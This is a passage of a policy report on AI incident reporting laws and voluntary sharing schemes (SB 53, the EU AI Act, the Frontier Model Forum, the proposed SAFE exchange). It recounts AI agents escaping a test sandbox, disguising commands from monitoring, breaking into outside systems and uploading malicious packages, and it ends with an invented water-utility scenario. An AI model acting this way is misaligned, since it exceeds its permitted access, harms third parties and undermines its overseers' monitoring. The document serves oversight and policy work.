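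The deception clause is the difficult one, because lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers this incident. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents had disguised some of their commands, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. However, the law also requires the behavior to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the cases METR found were small tests.

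Snow's answer did not discuss the individual clauses. Bauer-Kahan's list of thresholds covered computing power, money, injuries and damage, but not deception. METR published its findings in late August, so Snow was probably judging by injuries and damage alone. In any case, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and the state reviews only what someone sends it.

Legislators chose this narrow scope. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists, among the changes, narrowing some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is fair because an office that received reports of every minor bug would miss the serious ones. But AI companies disclosed only a handful of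 autonomous break-ins in the summer of 2026, and the office could have read a report on each.

A report under SB 53 would also have come too late to warn anyone. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, so it would have had until August 4 to file one. It told Hugging Face and the public two weeks before that deadline.

Even under a rule that covered near misses, a 15-day deadline would have been too long for the events of June 27. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue that day, so a report would have been due on July 12, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face. Only the forbidden internet access that a team saw on May 26 would have led to a report well before the break-in.

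Anthropic's incidents show two further gaps. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them. Guru also said that the incident had affected no customer data, though she may have meant the data of Anthropic's own customers. The bulk download of a victim's user data became public only in September. A developer that learns of something like this after filing a report in California may amend the report but does not have to.

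### Proposals to widen SB 53

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

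The word "could" is an improvement because the law would no longer require someone to be hurt first. The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's would clearly qualify. But the definition appears to require both a breach of security and a threat to confidential information. It might therefore exclude attacks that may be more dangerous for a hospital, such as an agent locking nurses out of the pharmacy system without being able to read patient records, or flooding a service with requests until it fails.

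Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that it revives parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. A governor can direct state agencies by order, but only the Legislature can change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

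Newsom's office replied to critics that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. But the department must review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition that excluded OpenAI's incident.

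The law also lets the emergency office accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. That would spare companies from filing twice. But the federal rule need not require companies to report to California, so the state might then receive no reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer, explains the purpose of SB 53. The law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and lets the government check what they say. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules. For that purpose 15 days is a reasonable deadline, since a policy adviser loses little by reading about an incident two weeks later, but the same delay would do the hospital great harm.

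The Carnegie writers say that California still has several decisions to get right, including how to sort incident reports, and that it must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the emergency office. That may ease Perez's worry that the office lacks expertise.

California can also demand information after an incident. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. A subpoena might produce an account of the decisions that METR agreed not to examine, such as the one on June 27. It would help future victims only if the state publishes what it learns or passes it on.

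### New York, Illinois, the EU and the US federal rule

Ziosi et al. note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and puts an office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of overseeing developers. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports based on the harm. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 instead puts the duty to report on the organization under attack.

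| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | By when | Must the recipient warn anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No. It may inform other parts of government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Broadly the same kinds as in California | 72 hours | It must issue yearly reports |
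| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The article on these reports contains no such duty |
| | | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | | A death | 10 days | |
| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |
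| US federal act of 2022 | Critical infrastructure operators, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | Partly. It must look for signs of ongoing threats that it can share |
| | | A ransom payment | 24 hours | |

The European code best fits what happened in July, because it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until July 25. A report under the code is also supposed to identify the victim or affected group and suggest what the authorities should do, which would make it much easier to turn into a warning.

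The two-day deadline for infrastructure applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a pharmacy system that fails overnight and works again in the morning may not qualify.

Nobody has to report under the federal act until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026. The draft covers hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the smallest utilities would not have to report.

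A phone call would do the most good on the night when an agent is still only guessing passwords at the hospital. But probably none of these laws requires anyone to report anything at that point, because the agent has not hurt anybody, disrupted anything or got in.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office then looked into the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

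No formal investigation had begun by December 6, when Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

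The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organization in the EU, which it should have been able to learn from an incident report. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers say it does not. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

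The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a company could argue that it never meant its agents to reach the real world. The exemption is also harder to apply to a model already on sale. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside a more capable pre-release model, which implies that Sol was no longer a prototype.

If the exemption covers escapes, European law has the same gap as California's, and companies would not have to report the incidents most likely to come as a surprise. Labs test their newest models before release, often with the safeguards off, so their most dangerous agents may all be exempt.

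### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The definition of a reportable incident determines which incidents a government hears about, and few people had tested such definitions on real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. They collected 27 candidates from AI rules and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept the ones that recurred and seemed workable.

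An assessor applies the criteria in order. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is of an excluded kind, such as military use. The third covers events that call for immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm: help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control. The fourth is whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, in which case the assessor judges them together. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses that reveal a weakness other companies or countries may share.

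Gomez and colleagues then applied these questions to ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the answer changed. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" (worth sharing information about) and three as "discard". The Claude Code spying campaign of 2025 called for immediate escalation. They classified an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, as an alert. Security researchers had reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, and a criminal could have done the same.

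They describe four design patterns through which laws miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A lab may see a model's weights leave its servers but never learn what the thief did with them. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
- **Judging each incident alone.** SB 53 counts casualties and damage from a single incident. Financial firms in the EU have to add up related computer failures that share a cause.
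- **Using thresholds that are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily tell whether a model has infringed fundamental rights under EU law. California's numbers are clear, but they leave out a breach that affects 10,000 people.
- **Looking only for events.** Some harms have no beginning or end, such as a chatbot's effect on users with mental illness. Gomez and colleagues would track their rate and report an abnormal rise.

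The first two patterns matter most for warnings. On the first, SB 53 is, if anything, stricter in requiring confirmed harm than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They cite the law's whistleblower section, where they find that a theft of weights can count if it causes property damage, but the section on companies' reports requires death or bodily injury. The Drift thefts of 2025 are an example of the second pattern. They might have looked minor to any one customer, but they affected hundreds of companies at once.

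Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* is persuasive about the wording of the laws but weaker as a test. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were correct. They ran the ten incidents through their own criteria, not through SB 53 or the AI Act, and they explain that the patterns came from comparing the laws with those criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

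A scheme built around incidents can easily overlook a failed warning. In the eighth case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems had flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. The case fails the first question in the criteria because AI did not cause the shooting. Excluding it may be right for a scheme about international emergencies, but someone had information that others needed. The same question would also exclude any other case in which a lab knew of a danger that its model had not created.

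### Do the reports reach anyone in danger?

These laws mostly require reports to governments and seldom require warnings to the organizations at risk. None of the AI laws in the table requires a lab to call the company its model is attacking. A government can make that call instead. It may know more people at hospitals and water utilities than a lab does, and a hospital has more reason to trust a call from a government than one from a stranger. The NRC makes such calls when it hears of a suspicious aircraft.

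Gomez and colleagues add a good argument for involving governments at all. Developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them, and the people who could judge the harm never see those signs. Compulsory reporting at least gets the information outside the company.

The NRC, however, has a written procedure for whom its duty officer should call. SB 53 only permits the state to pass reports on, and does not name victims, hospitals or other labs as recipients. The emergency office could still call a hospital, but no rule requires it to.

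California has more ways to pass on a warning than its law sets out. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the reporting portal, and Snow told the hearing that it works directly with CISA, the FBI, the Multi-State ISAC and infrastructure operators. It also pays for public bodies in California to join the Multi-State ISAC, and is contacting the state's more than 1,300 water districts through their counties. A warning about an agent in water systems could therefore spread quite widely. The free membership doesn't cover private hospitals, so the state would need another way to reach them.

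In August, California lacked a routine for using these contacts. Snow said the center was still writing its standard procedures for reports about AI, more than seven months after the law took effect. The law sets the office only one deadline for sharing information with anyone, which is for the yearly summary.

The EU's AI Office works as a regulator and can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. In December it was still reading the answers to questions it had sent in October. That pace suits an investigation, but a European lab reporting an attack in progress would need a faster route, probably through the national computer emergency response teams.

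Among the laws in the table, the US act of 2022 comes closest to requiring a warning. When a report involves an ongoing threat, CISA must immediately review it for technical signs it can anonymize and share with others who may need them. The act sets no deadline in hours for sharing them, and CISA has lost many of the staff who would do the work. The first report would also come from a victim, so a lab that noticed its own agent attacking a hospital would have no duty under the act to tell CISA unless the lab was itself a covered operator and the incident had harmed its own systems.

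Older laws show that legislatures can require companies to warn the people affected directly. As KQED points out, California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and those notices go to the people whose data was stolen. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires essential services, including cloud hosts, to tell customers who may be affected by a significant threat how they can protect themselves. Both laws put the duty on companies that have a relationship with the people at risk. A lab usually has no relationship with its agent's target, which may be why the AI laws don't include such a duty.

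Adding a duty to warn the target would take one clause. A lab that knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model is attacking an identifiable organization would have to try to contact that organization immediately and tell the government afterwards. Lawyers would want a guarantee that nobody could use the warning itself as an admission of fault.

One objection is that a duty triggered by knowledge gives a company a reason not to look for problems. Every deadline in the table that applies to labs already has this weakness, since each starts only when the developer finds out. OpenAI's proposal to make companies monitor their models during training and testing would help, because a lab that has to monitor its agents cannot easily claim that it didn't know what they were doing.

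## Voluntary exchanges between AI companies

Labs can share far more with one another than the law requires them to report to a government. In March 2025, sixteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers from their most advanced models. In August 2026, a much larger group led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a second exchange, for information about incidents in which AI agents get into other companies' systems.

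### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The 2025 agreement is voluntary, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum are party to it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may exchange:

- **Weaknesses in models**, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
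- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples are help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

The Forum uses "threat" to mean an attack on a model, not an attack by one, so a lab's agent attacking a hospital does not count. It fits better in the third category, capabilities of concern. When people at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet from a closed hacking test in May 2026, they could have described it to Anthropic under that category, but there is no public sign that they did.

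In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the channel to exchange other information, namely security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could help either a defender or an attacker.

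The most specific known use is detecting model copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three labs share information through the Forum to detect when Chinese competitors distill their models. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the Forum's director, Meserole, told Congress that this is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. The argument is fair, but labs also lose money from copying. They have less reason to report their own runaway agents, because doing so mostly helps their rivals, while catching a copier helps every member.

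The Frontier Model Forum has so far piloted the exchange only among its members, so infrastructure operators receive nothing from it directly. The Forum plans to add other frontier AI companies first and is exploring what it could share with governments.

Cloud hosts are in a better position, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out computers and develop models. However, it is unclear whether Amazon's AI researchers may pass what they learn to the AWS staff who handle abuse complaints. Forum members may use shared information only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, preparing incident response plans and fixing holes in their own systems. The published list does not include warning a customer or a stranger. The restriction is sensible for a working jailbreak, which could do damage if it spread, but the Forum could easily add an exception for organizations in immediate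 danger.

Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the sector information-sharing centers, and advised improving existing channels before building new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum had spent a year working out the agreement's legal protections with its members' lawyers, so a company without such an agreement probably finds it even harder to determine what it may share.

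### What SAFE would make members report

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week. On August 4 the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat led the drafting along with Hugging Face, the recent victim.

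The Forum's exchange is for labs, but SAFE would also take in deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and infrastructure operators. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Members would have to report three kinds of incident:

- An AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization.
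- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

The last trigger comes closest to a warning, because it could apply while the supply company's agent is still guessing the hospital's passwords. The company would have to act once somebody there suspected a problem and the agent carried on, even if there was no proof and the agent had not got in.

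Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, expects these to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes a story about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. He also says reports of software flaws are a poor substitute because an agent's misbehavior may have no patch and no recognizable signature (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

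OpenAI had at least three early signs that might count as near misses. If they did, and if members' four-business-day filing deadline ran from when staff saw each sign, SAFE would have heard about them before the July 11 break-in.

| What people at OpenAI saw | Report due | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: agents reach the internet from a closed test | June 1 | 40 |
| June 27: agents scan the internal network | July 2 | 9 |
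| July 5: agents have taken control of a package server | July 9 | 2 |

A report on June 1 would also have come nearly seven weeks before Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package. But Anthropic would have benefited only if SAFE had passed the report on quickly, and the deadlines that Axios lists apply to members, not to SAFE. OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognize what they were seeing, and those who let the test continue on June 27 probably would not have reported it.

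The scanning took place inside OpenAI's own network, which raises a question about SAFE's focus on harm to third parties. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, a security vendor's summary of a podcast about the draft, Brandon James Allen argues that SAFE should go further because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. But the Forum's brief, discussing compulsory reporting in general, argues that broad triggers bury serious incidents under minor ones. A short list of internal warning signs would address both concerns. It could include agents crossing a network boundary, using a password they have found, or coordinating without permission.

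### Intent and evidence

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An operator who believed a test environment was simulated may cite that belief to explain the incident but must still report it.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI could otherwise have found reasons to wait. Anthropic at first trusted its models' statements that everything was simulated, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. A company can argue for weeks about whether a model was confused, disobedient or badly instructed, but the victim needs to change its passwords either way. The nuclear plants' system for aircraft warnings has the same advantage.

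Members would have to preserve evidence as well as report. TinyFish's newsletter article *What the evidence list actually defines* lists nine categories of evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, its tool calls, its permissions, and any human approvals. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness, the ordinary program that carries out a model's instructions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators of the July intrusion would have needed such records from outside the model because the agents sometimes disguised the commands they were running.

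The newsletter objects that an event without the listed evidence may never count as an incident. A small deployer that keeps no record of its agent's actions would have little to submit, though its agent could do as much damage as any other. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that companies ask how much of the evidence they could produce if an agent had gone wrong yesterday. If the lab and the cloud host have agreed to store nothing, the deployer will have to keep the records itself.

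Collecting the evidence could also be dangerous because it includes credentials, and a store of working credentials from many companies would attract thieves. Members should cancel credentials before submitting them.

### The timetable

Cybersecurity Dive reports that SAFE members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare took ten days to notify its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have met the other deadlines last summer, counting from the day each identified its own role.

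| Step | Deadline in the draft | OpenAI, from July 20 | Anthropic, from July 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organizations | As soon as possible | Told Hugging Face the same day | Sent notices after three days; reached two of three |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | Had already published after one day | Published on the day it would have been due |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days | One day | Six days |
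| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | Technical report in August | Longer report on September 9 |

The timetable would therefore have made the most difference at the first step. The two labs would also have had to tell the owners of the other services that OpenAI's agents used and of all 15 systems that ran the package from Anthropic's model, since those owners would presumably count as affected.

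Separating the deadlines is also sensible. The Forum warns in its brief that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the root cause is already known. SAFE would ask for the facts first and the repairs later. However, the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", a large loophole that a cautious lawyer could use to delay publication for a long time.

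### Who has joined

SAFE is still a proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on the draft, which is on the code-sharing site GitHub. The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, wants SAFE to be neutral so that no single vendor controls the findings. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The Alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

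OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most to report, had not joined the Alliance when it published the draft, and it is unclear whether any has joined since. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* names Amazon as a new member, and Microsoft has contributed security tools. Both also belong to the Forum, so they could help connect the two exchanges.

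According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior in its models, along with six reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three labs are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could require its members to warn one another, but a hospital would still need a connection to it to receive those warnings.

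### How NASA protects pilots who report

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but airlines had no routine way to warn one another.

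The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. According to Mitiga, the program has received roughly two million reports so far.

To be useful as a warning system, SAFE would need a routine similar to the one NASA uses for aviation safety reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics write to NASA about things that went wrong. Analysts read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove details that identify the sender, return a slip proving that the person filed, and put the anonymous version in a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA also alerts whoever can fix it.

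An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years.

TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* criticizes SAFE for offering nothing like this. The article describes the pilots' protection as immunity, but that protection has limits that matter for AI. The Linux Foundation describes the NASA system as a way of analyzing accidents, but it excludes accidents. By analogy, an exact copy would have protected a report about the internet access OpenAI saw in May, but not one about the July break-in. In aviation, intent also matters, but only for the penalty. SAFE could require a report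 in every case and protect only companies that had not meant to do harm.

NASA's system also protects individuals, whereas SAFE's members would be organizations. An OpenAI employee who worried about the agents' message board would still need the company's approval to tell SAFE. If AI employees had a channel like the pilots', that employee could report it directly.

Anonymity would be harder for labs than for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies whose agents could run a large message board inside a hacking test, so other labs would probably guess the source of an anonymous report about one.

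### The argument over safe harbor

A safe harbor is legal protection for an organization that shares damaging information about itself. SAFE has no formal safe harbor, and under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." TinyFish points out that a victim's lawyer can demand in court the same records a company preserves for others to learn from, and expects companies to respond by reporting less.

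This worry is most serious for near misses. Suppose OpenAI had reported the forbidden internet access in May and Hugging Face had later sued. The report would have been written proof that OpenAI knew of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. Keeping quiet would not have removed the risk, since a court can also demand internal logs, but a lawyer can find and use a clear two-page report much more easily than one line among millions of log entries.

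The draft's supporters point to the security industry, where companies already exchange information about attacks. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. His account is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the labs that had stayed out felt the same way. The comparison with the security industry is also imperfect, because a SAFE member would often be reporting damage by its own agent rather than details of someone else's crime, such as an attacker's address.

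The better evidence for the supporters is that OpenAI and Anthropic published their break-ins without a safe harbor, so companies evidently don't need that protection for every report. But both companies had outsiders to notify, and an incident is hard to keep secret once an outsider knows about it. A lab that finds a near miss in its own network has nobody to notify and can keep it quiet indefinitely.

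Parnes thinks SAFE can work only if its purpose is learning and engineers lead the discussion. He thinks disclosure rules such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline encourage companies to share the minimum. But SAFE also has a four-day deadline, and a public report may follow within 30 days, so lawyers will probably want to read the first report before the company sends it. This is another reason to send the victim a short, separate warning before the report.

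SAFE cannot create a real safe harbor on its own, because only legislators can extend the 2015 information-sharing law to cover the incident itself as well as the act of sharing it. A regulator could still follow the FAA's example and promise not to use near-miss reports in its own cases. That would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would give a lab's lawyers one less reason to oppose sharing.

### The White House accord

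The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step requires a company to warn another one, though an internal team might notice a runaway agent sooner and an auditor might ask why nobody had warned the victim.

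Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The government could use them to add such a duty, for example by requiring each company to keep a contact on call at all hours and to notify any organization its agents attack. The group of six would be well suited to this because it includes both Nvidia, which leads the Alliance, and the three big labs that had stayed out of the Alliance.

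### Compulsory reports and responses agreed in advance

Joining SAFE would be voluntary, and the Alliance could do little about a member that ignored its recommendations. *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a compulsory system based on US practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to make a "national security case" for it. After release, the developer would have to report incidents to a government agency, which would help change the developer's safety and security procedures.

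Such an agency would give SAFE's findings some force. If SAFE noticed that several labs had left test machines connected to the internet, the agency could make sure the others disconnected theirs. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, criticizes current rules for not reliably leading to independent investigations. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the July break-in, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. A weakness of Ortega's proposal is that it covers models after release, while the main model in that break-in was an unreleased prototype.

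It would also help if SAFE's members committed in advance to what they will do when a warning arrives. SAFE sets deadlines for sending information, but a warning only helps if the recipient reads it and acts on it. Labs could agree, for instance, that if one of them reports an agent escaping from a test, the others will pause similar tests until they have checked their network connections. Under such a rule, a warning from Anthropic on July 24 could have led the UK AI Security Institute to pause its tests in time.

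Labs may fear that a competitor could stop their work with a false or exaggerated report. Limiting the pause to, say, 24 hours unless the lab found a problem of its own would reduce that risk. Cloud hosts could similarly promise to suspend an account for an hour while they examine a lab's evidence. Infrastructure operators could promise only small precautions, such as closing remote connections they are not using.

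## A warning followed hour by hour: an AI agent probing a water utility

Promises like these would be tested hardest on a weekend night, at an organization with no security staff. In this invented case, a company that services pumps uses an AI agent to collect readings from its customers' equipment. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud machine and sends its requests to a lab's model. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an outdated address on the agent's list leads it to the control network of a Midwestern town of 5,000 people, which is not a customer. The agent gets no readings, so it starts guessing passwords.

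The town's water utility has two operators and doesn't belong to an information-sharing center. The pump company is closed until Monday. Nothing has broken yet, but the pump's controller can be reached from the internet and still has its factory password, so the agent could soon be able to switch the pump off.

Such weaknesses are common. Kovacs (2026, *CISA*) reports that CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July 2026. Some of the devices still had default passwords, according to McLaughlin (2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

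### How water utilities hear about attacks

WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, reaches the utilities that supply most Americans but very few of the small ones. In July 2024 it had more than 600 members, over 70% of them utilities, which together served nearly 70% of the population, according to WaterISAC (2024). Hill (2026), a utility manager from Alabama, told Congress that the country has about 50,000 community drinking water systems and that 91% of them are small and rural. So only about 1% of systems were members. The invented town could have joined free for a year under a pilot that WaterISAC (2026) announced in July for rural association members serving fewer than 10,000 people, but it would have had to apply.

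The attacks began on Sunday, July 26, 2026. Four days earlier, CISA had warned that intruders were getting into the kind of controller attacked, repeating advice that TechRadar says utilities had mostly ignored. In Braham, Minnesota, an operator found the pump stopped on Monday morning, and the town learned from the state's IT staff that others had the same problem. WaterISAC quickly held a call for its members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a joint alert on Thursday.

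A phone call from CISA would be quicker, but fewer people are available to make one. The agency's field advisers are often the first federal contact in an incident, and their number has fallen from 164 to about 97, or about two per state, according to Security Boulevard's *While TSA Made Headlines, CISA Went Dark* (2026).

### If the lab notices first

If a lab handled customers' agents as quickly as OpenAI now plans to handle its own tests, it could cut off the pump company's access to the model within an hour, by 3 a.m., without needing anyone else's agreement. That timeline is optimistic, since Anthropic took ten days to map the spying campaign of 2025, though it banned accounts as it investigated.

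The town still needs a call, because the agent may have changed a setting and the controller is still open to anyone else. The lab can hand over the controller's network address, the passwords the agent tried and when it tried them, but it may not know whose controller it is. If the login screen showed the town's name, the lab can look up the town. Otherwise, CISA may have to subpoena the internet provider for the name, which is unlikely to produce an answer the same night.

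The town hall's phone will probably go to voicemail, so the lab would do better to call the local police dispatcher, who answers at night and can send an officer to an operator's home. The lab needs the dispatcher's ordinary number, because 911 connects callers to their own local center. It should also call CISA, which can check whether other utilities are affected. If all this takes two hours, which is a guess, an officer would reach the operator's door at 5 a.m.

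The operator then has to believe the message. On a Friday afternoon in November 2023, the FBI telephoned the electric and water department in Littleton, Massachusetts, about Chinese hackers in its network. The American Public Power Association recounts that Nick Lawler, who took the call, thought it was a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click a link sent to his personal email. Lawler called the local FBI office and still had doubts. He came round after federal agents arrived at his office on Monday. (The Record names a different manager as the person who took the call, but gives the same days.)

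If the FBI needed a weekend to be believed, a stranger phoning from an AI company would probably have a harder time. The lab should not send a link. It should ask the utility to unplug the controller's internet connection and run the pump by hand, because doing so causes little harm if the call is a hoax.

The lab may also delay the call, since its lawyers might first want to know what the agent did before anyone admits to it. Anthropic took three days to notify its models' victims after identifying them. At that pace, the town would hear on Tuesday.

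### If the cloud host notices first

The host sees one of its machines making hundreds of failed login attempts. It cannot read the agent's instructions, which go to the lab, but it can see that the machine keeps connecting to the lab's servers. It could therefore alert the lab as well as its own customer.

The host can suspend the machine once someone decides to. The UK AI Security Institute ended its own runs within an hour of noticing trouble, but a host would be interrupting a customer's work without knowing whether the same machine also monitors pumps in 50 other towns. The host may well follow the usual practice of emailing the account holder first. The pump company would read that email at about 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours after the probing began.

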